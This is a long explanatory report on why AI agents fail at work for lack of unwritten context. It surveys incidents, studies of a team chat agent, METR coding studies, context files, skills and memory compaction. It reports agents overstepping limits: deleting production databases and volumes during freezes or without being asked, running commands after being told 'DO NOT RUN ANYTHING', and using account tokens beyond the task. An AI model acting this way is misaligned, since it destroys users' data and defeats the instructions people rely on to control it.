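### Missing facts, ignored rules and excess access

Each case has three candidate explanations, and the accounts support them to different degrees.

| Case | Fact that could have changed the action | Instruction that the agent broke | Access beyond what the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The freeze still applied (dropped or disregarded) | Change nothing; show changes first | Live data, from a development session |
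| PocketOS | The deletion would reach production (unfetched) | No destructive commands without a request | A token for the whole account |
| DataTalks.Club | The state file listed the live platform (probably unfetched) | Remove only the duplicates | Terraform commands without review |
| Kiro | Unknown | Unknown | A role broader than expected |

The DataTalks.Club incident is the strongest case for missing context as the cause. The agent was following its instruction as far as it could tell, and the instruction failed because of a false belief about one file. Knowing what the file contained would almost certainly have stopped the command, since neither Grigorev nor the agent had any reason to want the platform deleted. Missing context also partly explains the PocketOS incident, because an agent trying to repair staging gains nothing by deleting live bookings. A rule that protects production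 can only work if the agent can tell what production is. Abdelwahab makes a similar point when he writes that a person knows staging and production mean different things even where the API treats them the same, while an agent often doesn't know this or has the wrong idea.

But at PocketOS the missing fact affected the size of the loss more than whether the agent deleted anything. If the volume had contained only test data, the agent would still have deleted something nobody had asked it to touch, using a key that Crane had created for another purpose. It would have broken the same rule, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard about it. Companies that count only harmful deletions will underestimate how often their agents delete things without being asked.

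Missing context explains the Replit case less well, and the same is true of an earlier case that Crane mentions. He reports that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. The harness therefore failed to enforce the limit, but the agent also disobeyed a clear instruction, so more facts about the organization would not have helped.

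The third explanation, excess access, partly explains every case in the table. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. The customer antjanlaban's post supports the general point, since it is written in the first person, doesn't mention an agent, and describes losing a production volume through the same kind of request. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* goes further, concluding that the architecture around the model failed, not the model. However, ServiceNow sells a product for controlling agents, and the article describes an agent that had every rule and broke them.

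Most of these diagnoses favor the party offering them. Crane, who had stored the token in his project's files, blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Railway admits faults in its API but emphasizes that the agent misread its task. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames a user's access settings.

Excessive access explains only part of the danger. Railway's API had worked the same way for years, and deployment scripts relied on it. A script runs only the commands somebody wrote into it, so a powerful token in an unrelated file did little harm as long as scripts were the only programs reading those files. An agent that meets an error may search the project for another way forward and find the token. How much access is too much therefore depends partly on what the agent does when it gets stuck, and Crane couldn't have learned that from his token's permissions, even if Railway had displayed them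 clearly.

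## Team norms and expectations that colleagues never state

Most errors that agents make because they are missing a fact don't break anything. An agent comments on the wrong document or messages somebody who didn't need to know, which annoys several people and wastes a few minutes of their time. Companies rarely write incident reports about these errors, so researchers have to ask the people affected.

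### An agent with its own account

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which its developers designed to join a whole team instead of serving one user. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used it in their group chats, documents and bug trackers, and it wrote over 11,000 responses. The researchers don't name the company, but they all work for Google.

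Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to folders and code as it would for a new colleague. People could call on it by tagging it. It also acted unasked, for example by filing a bug report after reading about a bug in a chat, or by scheduling a meeting that seemed necessary. Each team had its own copy, and anyone could hide a message or document from the agent by tagging it #NoAgent.

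Three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and their experience with the agent ranged from a week to five months. The researchers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, and asked everyone to recall a time when it had helped and a time when it had done harm. The interviews are good for finding out what kinds of errors occur, but they can't show how many of the 11,000 responses contained one.

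### Which documents count

People who work together know which files in a shared folder still matter. Team Agent treated every file as equally current, and in discussions it cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land", as one user put it. The unwritten norm is that a document has authority only while the team relies on it, and nobody labels an abandoned draft because the people likely to open it already know it was abandoned.

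The agent also compared versions of documents and reported the differences as contradictions. One morning a team's developers found a batch of comments about passages that were supposedly wrong or out of date, and they left their own work to deal with them. The agent didn't know two of the team's norms. People don't correct earlier versions of a document, because those versions record what people thought at the time. Comments also take up colleagues' time, so an engineer who found twenty discrepancies would probably ask one person about them before writing twenty comments.

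When people brainstormed in chat, Team Agent sometimes turned their ideas into documents, which one user said nobody ever opened. Colleagues understand that brainstorming doesn't commit anyone to anything. The unread files could also do harm later, because an agent that treats everything in the folder as current may cite them.

Checking each file's date would have helped only a little, because a three-year-old policy can still be in force and the team may already have dropped a draft from yesterday.

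### Whom to involve and what to pass on

Team Agent tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. According to Qadri and colleagues, it confused the vice president's position in the organization with a role in the workflow. The norm is to tag the people who will work on a bug and go to an executive only for a decision. An organization chart doesn't include this rule, but a new employee could learn it by seeing whom colleagues tagged in older bugs or by getting an awkward reply to a first mistake.

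A user had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the user replied that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. Having access to a file does not mean having permission to share it, and people decide when others see their unfinished work.

The agent had a clue in this case, because someone who can't wait to show something hasn't shown it yet and plans to. Inferring this takes some sense of how people feel about half-finished work, which is part of what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. A rule against sharing files without permission would have prevented the error, but it would also have stopped the agent from passing on the many files that nobody minds sharing.

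### Arguments, jokes and emoji

Team Agent interrupted lively discussions to point out that two people were talking about different things and offer them a meeting. One user said that the team had been doing fine in the chat and that people often weren't disagreeing, only adding points of view. Arguing in the open was normal in that team. Another user said the offer was worse than a useless message, because once somebody has proposed a meeting, two colleagues who never wanted one have to turn each other down.

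The agent also took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately messaged the person who made it to object to the language and mood. It missed the norm that the team chat is partly for socializing and that people there don't mean everything literally.

People react to a message with an emoji to show that they have seen it or are dealing with it. Team Agent also added emoji reactions, and one user described a "bystander effect" when asking for help. Colleagues saw the agent's response, assumed somebody was handling the request and said nothing, while the agent gave no real help.

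### Information that belongs in one chat

Some teams used a single copy of Team Agent, with one shared memory, in several chats, such as a channel for the team's leaders, a channel for everyone on the team and a forum for many teams. Users worried that the agent would repeat to 1,500 people something it had learned in a chat of 20. Qadri and colleagues describe no such leak, but the worry led people to move sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent couldn't see. The norm is that what people may repeat depends on who is listening, even when nobody has called the information confidential.

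The developers had already kept everything in a user's private conversation with the agent out of its group chats, which protected privacy but made the agent less useful. One user compared it with a human program manager, who lets what she hears in private guide her work with the group without repeating it. One user wanted similar discretion in the leaders' channel, from an agent that knew the discussion and also knew what to leave out elsewhere. Another user doubted that anyone could write a rule for this, since even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share widely.

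When conversations move to places the agent can't read, it also has less information about the team. One user thought their team had used its chat less since the agent was introduced, although nobody measured this.

### What Team Agent did well

The agent also found information that people had lost. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it produced one that the author had posted a month earlier and that people had lost track of among other messages. The lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent got two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. It found a software bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. It also did much routine work, such as summarizing discussions and tracking projects, and one user called it a "lifesaver".

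Another user was glad when the agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, but almost the same suggestion annoyed the team whose debate it interrupted. Qadri and colleagues explain that the agent could read the structure of a conversation, such as the number of messages, but not what the conversation meant to the people in it. If so, the two exchanges looked much the same to the agent, although one had stalled and the other was going well. The interviews fit this explanation but don't test it.

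The agent lost much of its audience because of these errors. One user learned early not to trust it and began to ignore it, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Some teams gave it only low-stakes work inside their own chat, much as the IBM teams started newcomers on small tasks. But one user noticed that people take time to explain things to a junior colleague, while they expect an agent to be useful already. If that attitude is common, agents get fewer of the corrections that teach new employees a team's norms.

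These findings come from one company, whose staff are used to trying out new AI, and rely on what users remembered. Team Agent's developers are also co-authors. The researchers did not help build the agent, and they alone controlled the recruitment, analysis and framing. The developers saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotations before they reviewed the finished paper. Both groups work for the same company, though it is hard to see what it would gain from inventing failures. The agent's design probably matters more to how widely the results apply, because it was built to take the initiative, and an agent that waits for requests would have had fewer chances to tag a vice president.

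### Standards that reviewers apply to code

Programmers also hold one another to standards that they have only partly written down. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, collected evidence on this for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 16 open-source developers completed 246 real tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

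The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The researchers examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five, one of which was undocumented knowledge about the project. Developers told them that the AI acted like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place to make a change. One said a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, where something older still depended on it. The model didn't know this, and the developer found such things very hard to convey to it. The invoicing job that still reads the old database is a similar case.

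The 19% does not measure the effect of missing context. The researchers' only evidence for this factor was developers' remarks, some possibly prompted by targeted questions, and they describe their analysis of causes as speculative. The other four factors included developers' expertise and unreliable output; developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. At least once, the AI supplied project knowledge that a developer lacked. The developer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change and learned of a helper function they hadn't known existed.

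The remarks qualify Bakal's argument that open-source projects largely escape the problem because their conventions are in the repository. These repositories were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code on average, and people who had worked on them for years still relied on knowledge that nobody had recorded in them.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks for that reason, presumably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR believes the true speedup is probably larger. The experiment didn't isolate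 the effect of missing context, so it can't show whether newer tools cope better with it.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. The first trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates, since its participants misjudged even the direction of the effect.

### Code that passes its tests and still gets turned down

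METR's later paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) bears more directly on unstated standards. It examined fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which were which. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the human ones.

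Unstated standards explain only some of the rejections. The maintainers gave a main reason for each one, and one category was code quality, which included wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards. Other fixes failed to solve the problem or broke something else, which would be wrong in any organization. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that many rejections were of this kind.

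The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. This suggests that some of the reviewers' objections concern general good practice, which a model can learn without being told about the project.

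Tests can also contain unstated expectations. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tasks in such benchmarks come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. A test written for one particular change may reject another correct solution, and an agent can fail because it never saw the discussion behind that change. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests.

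### A routine form and a conversation three weeks earlier

Sudhir's Harvard Business Review article, *Designing Agentic AI Systems Around Your Company's Implicit Rules*, examines the same kind of gap in customer service. OODA Loop's *How to Design Agentic Systems Around the Implicit Rules* describes its central case. A wealthy client of a financial services firm called to change her beneficiaries, the people who would inherit her accounts. An AI agent classified the request correctly, operations processed it, and another agent confirmed it with a standard message.

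At her quarterly review three weeks earlier, the client had brought up estate planning, asked casually about moving accounts between firms and mentioned a friend who had consolidated hers elsewhere. None of this was in the firm's customer database, but her advisor, who had managed her portfolio for two years, would have seen the request as a possible first step toward a much larger decision.

The remarks were small talk at the review and became meaningful only when the form arrived. To record them, the advisor would have had to guess which of many casual remarks would matter later. The firm could more easily have required somebody to tell the advisor about any change of beneficiary on a large account before confirming it. That rule takes one sentence, and it brings the request to the person who can interpret it, without anyone having to describe the warning signs.

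A human clerk who had never met the client would have missed them too, so the mistake was partly due to how the firm divided the work. OODA Loop doesn't name the firm or report whether the client left, so the case illustrates the problem clearly but is poor evidence of how much harm it does. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on their experience of building agents for several organizations, claims more generally that informal rules rarely reach formal documentation and that agents built without them break down in real conditions, but it doesn't measure how often.

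Sudhir recommends using the introduction of agents as an "X-ray" of the unwritten arrangements a company depends on. Team Agent had a similar effect by accident. Its users told interviewers quite precisely what an emoji means in their chat, which they probably had no reason to put into words until an agent used one wrongly.

### Norms that colleagues disagree about

Employees have to agree on their company's norms before the company can teach those norms to an agent. Team Agent's users agreed on some norms and were sharply divided about others.

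| What the agent did or might do | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Comment privately on how somebody behaved in the chat | One user thought this encouraged good behavior | Another was "freaked" out when a teammate got such a message |
| Behave in a friendly, sociable way | One user trusted it more for this | Another said that no real personal assistant sends emoji |
| Give feedback on people's work or conduct | A manager would welcome it where no person dared to speak up | One user thought that only managers should do this |
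| Push back instead of deferring | One user wanted it to, as a good program manager would | Some people dislike an agent telling them what to do |

None of the users defended sharing the poster or tagging the vice president. The disagreements are mostly about how an agent should treat people, and nobody has had long to form habits about that. Norms about documents, bugs and unfinished work are much older, so a team could probably state them with little argument, at least for ordinary cases.

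Even long-established standards leave room for disagreement. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human fixes, all of which their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may have happened because the fixes were old and the maintainers judged them without the projects' usual automatic checks. But on average they rated these fixes as about 90% of the way to something they would accept. They seem to have shared most of the standard and differed over the last details, and METR attributes those differences partly to personal judgment. An agent could learn the shared part and still have its fixes rejected about as often as an experienced human's.

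Newcomers learn about disagreements of this kind. After a few code reviews, an engineer knows that one maintainer wants short functions and another cares more about comments, and writes accordingly. An agent given one document headed "our standards" has the average of these preferences, or the preferences of whoever wrote it. One user of Team Agent compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Teams that want consistent behavior have to decide whose instructions count, which they may never have done for a human intern because interns work it out for themselves.

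Qadri and colleagues recommend that each team decide how its agent should behave and what limits it should have. One of their interviewees proposed a company-wide code of conduct for agents that allows local variations. Either set of rules would need regular revision, because the agent's presence changes the norms. For example, once the agent reacts to messages with emoji, an emoji is weaker evidence that somebody is dealing with a request. METR expects a similar change in open-source software, where maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more of the code.

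## Giving agents written context

A team that knows which facts and norms its agent lacks can write them down. The text then has to reach the context window, usually in one of three ways: the harness loads a file at the start of every session, the harness loads instructions when a task seems to call for them, or the agent searches the company's documents and chats.

### Files that load at the start

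Context files mostly describe how to build, test and organize code. Chatlatanagulchai and Li (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, surveyed the 2,303 files that Bakal cites. Testing appeared in 75.9% of them, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. (Bakal's figure of 14.5% for governance and security appears to be the performance figure.) According to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of 12,110 rules files for the coding tool Cursor classified about 4.4% of the instructions as concerning security.

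The harness loads the whole file, whatever the task. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two popular agents do this. Claude Code puts the project's CLAUDE.md into a user message right after the system prompt and tells the model it must follow the contents exactly. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does much the same with AGENTS.md, but without the emphatic wording. Both also load a personal file that applies to all of a user's projects.

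Each agent harness looks for instruction files with particular names, so an agent may never see company rules saved under another name. The versions of Claude Code tested in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) did not read AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan had to import it with a line in CLAUDE.md.

### Skills

A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, and the harness loads it only when the task seems to need it. At Yahoo, where Bakal works, a team wrote 87 skills for tasks such as logging in to cloud services and responding to outages. Each skill lists trigger words and error messages. When an engineer's question contains one, the assistant loads the procedure, the policies behind it and the names of skills that should follow. So when an engineer asks to deploy a service, the assistant can also bring in the security steps that come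 after deployment, without anyone asking for them.

This keeps the context window fairly clear. The open standard for skills recommends keeping each one under 5,000 tokens, so 87 skills at that limit would take up 435,000 tokens if they all loaded at once. Bakal estimates that a 2,000-token operations guide could shrink to a 300-token skill without losing anything the agent needs, though this is an illustration, not a measurement.

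Skills fail when the wrong one loads or none does. At Yahoo, a question about a team's build system loaded another team's generic skill, which gave the wrong answer. The assistant also sometimes used the company's search engine first. Engineers who had not updated their copy of the skills got old guidance with no sign that it was old. The request to clean up the old database would not load a skill about invoicing, because it contains no word that would trigger one.

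### Search over documents and chat

Search can reach everything the company has written, including material that nobody prepared for agents. The agent sends a query, and the search system returns passages that resemble it. Only those passages use tokens, although an agent that opens many pages can still use many.

Bakal objects that retrieval systems select passages by similarity to the query, not by importance for the action. A passage about storage costs may match the query "old database" better than the one sentence about tax tables. The passages also lack the background that colleagues use to judge them, as when Team Agent cited abandoned drafts. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of preliminary and final financial figures, which finance staff tell apart without thinking.

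Written context helps only if the agent decides to read it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. In that study, agents working without a reminder opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

That figure suggests that a fact belongs in the file that always loads if nothing in a task would prompt an agent to look for it. A freeze is the clearest example. The agent can look up other facts when it needs them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends leaving common language conventions, framework summaries and directory descriptions to retrieval, though a short project-specific command may belong in the file.

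### Whether context files improve the work

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files at ETH Zurich. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, which averaged 641 words, and added 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of model and harness, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, attempted the tasks with no file, with a file the agent had generated, and with the developers' file where one existed.

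| Context file | Success, compared with no file | Cost, compared with no file |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, popular projects | 0.5% lower | 20% higher |
| Machine-written, little-known projects | 2% lower | 23% higher |
| Developer-written, little-known projects | 2.4% higher | Up to 19% higher |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones. The differences are too small to support Bakal's claim that context files reduced success in this study.

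The extra cost came from agents following the instructions in the context files. They ran more tests, read more files and used more reasoning tokens. Most of the machine-written context files included overviews of the code, but these did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

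Newer models gave a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 17, three times under each condition. Sonnet passed 53.3% of its runs with no context, 55.6% with the whole context file loaded, and 55.6% with a wiki it could consult. GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% under the same three conditions. Khatri examined the near misses and found errors of design and implementation, none of them explained by a missing fact about the project. The experiment was small, though, and would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

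One project's file did contain a useful local warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Sonnet ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without it, 2.44 times with the file loaded and 1.67 times with the wiki. Sonnet's attempts took about 24% less time with context. Khatri noticed this only afterwards and calls it exploratory.

Neither experiment was designed to measure errors caused by missing local facts. In both, a task counted as solved if the code passed its tests, so an agent that released the code during a freeze would still have passed. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite vague task descriptions in detail, which removed many of the gaps a context file might have filled.

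The best evidence that the files supply local facts comes from agents' use of tools. Agents used *uv*, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Some of the difference may come from projects that don't use uv.

### Work that starts with a full brief

Another benchmark shows how much a good result can depend on the person who wrote the brief. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks covering 44 occupations. A task took an expert about seven hours, and its prompt contained the full context, sometimes with more than a dozen reference files. Other experts then compared the models' work with the professionals' without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least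 as well as the professional on 47.6% of the 220 tasks they graded.

OpenAI, which built the benchmark, also tried giving models less context, and they performed worse. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. They also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. The 47.6% therefore measures a model's performance after an expert has worked out what the model needs to know. Models have improved a great deal since, but a manager who types a five-word request still hasn't done that work for them.

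### What happens as rules multiply

If a team adds a rule to the file after every incident, an agent may become less likely to follow all of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as using an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain word. A program checked every rule. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that followed all of them fell from 94% at 10 rules to 75% at 20, 24% at 40 and zero at 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or plain prose made no consistent difference.

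Some of this decline is arithmetic, because each added rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet had obeyed every rule independently and equally often, its 94% rate of perfect essays at 10 rules would mean it followed each rule 99.4% of the time, which predicts about 77% perfect essays at 40 rules. The actual rate was 24%, which shows that the rules also interfered with one another or received less attention. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension and conflict between instructions help explain why models follow fewer of them as they accumulate.

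Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, and all of its rules applied to every essay, whereas most lines in a context file have nothing to do with the current task. McMillan tested something closer to this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a short comment. The file's length (25 or 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, and the presence of a second file that contradicted it had no detectable effect on compliance.

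However, compliance fell as the sessions went on. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would add the comment were about 5.6% lower, and agents that forgot the comment often did so within the first few functions. The decline was uneven, appeared in two of the three longer tasks, and was noticed only during the analysis. The rule was also easy to follow and never got in the way of the work, unlike a ban on deleting things. Together, the two studies suggest that irrelevant background reduces compliance with a rule less than many simultaneous demands do.

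### When the file is out of date

Companies seldom revise context files. Xu and Wu cite a count of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after they were added. In a separate check of 356 public repositories, 23% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Chatlatanagulchai and Li, by contrast, found that developers add to their files often and in small steps. The difference may be due to the projects studied, and adding to a file doesn't remove its outdated lines.

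Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated file by building 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify *print* for progress messages when every module used a logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict only twice. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

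Xu and Wu attribute this to how developers train models. Developers train them to put instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot redirect them, and the harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, for instance by delivering the same file as tool output.

An instruction in the user's personal file to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. It also stopped the rewriting, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. But in all 40 projects, the documentation was outdated, not the code. If a team had just adopted a new convention and not yet changed its code, the same instruction would lead agents to copy the old one. It also doesn't help with facts that aren't in the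 code, such as a freeze.

### Who pays for the missing context

Bakal argues that when a company lacks good written context, its senior engineers have to correct its agents' guesses. The failed attempts stay in the context window, which makes the next answer worse. The people who know the company best are best able to make the corrections, and Bakal calls their lost time the "institutional knowledge tax". He expects senior engineers to stop using agents when this tax outweighs the benefit.

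His proposal, Knowledge Activation, is to write this knowledge down once, as skills that agents load when they need them. He published it in March 2026 and in June added a test, based on an anonymous survey at Yahoo about the 87 skills. Of the 67 engineers who replied, 40 were active users, and they reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week (confidence interval 1.6 to 3.6 hours). Three quarters agreed that the skills reduced the mental effort of remembering company conventions.

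This is weak evidence that the skills work, and it does not test the claim about senior engineers. Nobody counted corrections or timed tasks before and after. Half of the active users had received a more capable model during the same period, and 21 of the 40 came from the business unit that maintained the skills. METR's first trial also showed how wrong developers' own estimates of time saved can be. In the survey's one comparison, 60% of users found the assistant noticeably or dramatically better with the skills than with the company's search tools.

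Somebody also has to write and maintain the skills. At Yahoo, most contributions came from the maintaining team, and every change had to meet 24 criteria. About 12% of the company's engineers had installed the skills. Skills could still save time overall, since one engineer's hour of writing might replace many corrections, but Bakal's survey didn't measure that.

### Two entries for the invented company

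The freeze and the production database are both facts that an agent would not think to look up, so they belong in the file that always loads. A freeze entry might read:

For example, under a written entry on change freezes, agents must not release, delete or reconfigure anything on a live server during a freeze, but they may read data and edit code that they do not release. The "Change freezes" calendar is the source of truth. Agents must check it before every change to a live server and assume that a freeze is on if they cannot open it. Each freeze ends at the time shown in the calendar. Agents may make repairs during an outage if the head of operations has approved that particular change in writing. The entry lists the operations engineer on call as the contact, and operations reviews it on 1 March.

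The poor version is "IMPORTANT: code freeze, do not deploy." It has no end date, so it will outlast the freeze. It also forbids only deploying, so an agent could follow it exactly and still change a live system during the audit by archiving database tables. Because it lists no exceptions or contact, an agent facing an outage on Saturday may refuse an urgent repair or trust anyone who claims to have permission.

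The second entry has to deal with a misleading name:

For example, an agent's written context could include an entry on the production database, covering every command that changes or deletes data, settings or disks. Under this entry, the agent goes by the "role" field in the server inventory, not by server names, because a server with "staging" in its name holds live data. It looks up the role again for each task, since an outage can move the data overnight. The entry also notes that deleting a disk deletes the backups on it, and that the restarts listed in the operations handbook need no approval. It lists the database engineer on call as the contact and lapses on 1 March unless the database team renews it.

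An example of poor written context is "Production is db-main. Never touch production." Naming one server implies, by the kind of inference Grice described, that the others are safe, which makes the agent more likely to change a production server with a misleading name. "Never touch" also forbids harmless reading, so engineers will soon tell the agent to ignore the rule, and it will then have no rule against harmful commands.

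The good entry is only as reliable as the inventory, but people who move data during an outage have just one record to correct, and they use that record themselves. Both entries are only text, which an agent may disregard, so some companies also have their systems enforce such rules.

### Facts that nobody thinks to write

An agent that followed both entries could still stop the invoices. It would wait until the freeze ended on Monday, check the inventory to confirm that the old database was not production, and delete it. The engineer who wrote the entries may know that the invoicing job reads that database but not have thought to mention it, because she was writing about freezes and servers.

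A good skill can give readers information they would not have known to ask for. Two thirds of the active users at Yahoo agreed that the skills often brought up requirements they had not thought about. But the people writing the skills had to think of those requirements instead.

Yahoo's engineers also filed 26 reports of missing or faulty guidance in the first 57 days. These improved the skills, but somebody had to notice an incorrect or incomplete answer before filing one. Li and Zhao's O-I-B-A-R method has the same limit, since it starts from a failure. Bakal's skills included a fallback that searches the company's documents when no skill fits, but repeated correction or the agent's low confidence usually triggers it. Neither would occur with the old database, where the request looks complete and the command works, so nobody would have filed a report about the invoicing job before the first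 morning without invoices.

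## Memory and learning on the job

Context files, skills and search all depend on somebody noticing that a fact is missing and writing it down. An agent could take over part of that work if it kept what people told it in one session and used it in the next.

Researchers call this continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark, defines it as improving over time through experience while keeping useful earlier abilities, and expresses it in one formula:

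(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and s for everything the harness keeps outside the model. U is the procedure that updates the two after a new experience e, such as a correction from a user. An agent can do this in four main ways:

- It writes notes or skills for itself, and the harness loads them in later sessions.
- The harness stores records of past work, or facts extracted from them, and searches them when a new task arrives.
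- When the context window is nearly full, the harness has a model summarize the session and continues from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*.
- The developer trains the model further on the agent's experience, which changes the weights. Researchers have known since 1989 that new training can overwrite what a network learned earlier.

Commercial agents rely mainly on stored text. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Cowork and Codex have preset procedures for memories and skills but let the agent choose what to keep within them. Claude Code and Codex also compact long sessions automatically. Anthropic offers developers who build their own agents one function that summarizes and others that delete old tool results or earlier reasoning from the context window, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

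### One correction and what can go wrong with it

Suppose the agent drafts a renewal notice on a Friday in May, and the manager types, "We never email that client on Fridays." She doesn't explain that the client's contact has medical treatment on Fridays, when the contact's mail goes to an inbox her whole office reads.

To store the correction, the agent has to recognize that it will matter again and put it into words. "That client" is clear only in this conversation, so a note that copies the manager's sentence will be useless later. "Don't email clients on Fridays" is too broad, and "don't send renewal notices to this client on Fridays" is too narrow. Without knowing the reason for the correction, the agent has little basis for deciding how broad the rule should be.

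The harness then has to retrieve the note at the right moment. If it searches by similarity, it compares the new task with the stored notes. A request to send Dana the quarterly figures contains neither the client's name nor the word "Friday", so the search may miss the note, leaving it unfetched like the wiki paragraph about the invoicing job.

Even with a note in its context window against emailing on Fridays, an agent may apply the rule wrongly. On Thursday evening it may schedule an email for eight the next morning. On Friday it may send a calendar invitation, which isn't an email but lands in the same inbox. A colleague who knew the reason for the rule would probably avoid both errors.

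Somebody also has to revise the note when the facts change. In September the contact leaves, and her successor works on Fridays and would like to get email then. Human colleagues might hear about this over lunch, but the agent is unlikely to discover it by itself, because it never emails the client on a Friday and so never gets a reply showing that the rule is out of date.

The agent can also lose the correction on the first day, if its context window fills up before it has written a note and the summary of that context leaves out what the manager said.

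### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues measured this loss by running agents on long tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and varying when and how it compacted the session. Changing the number of tokens that triggered compaction had little effect on how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the work, but rules were lost when sessions were compacted. In one benchmark, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

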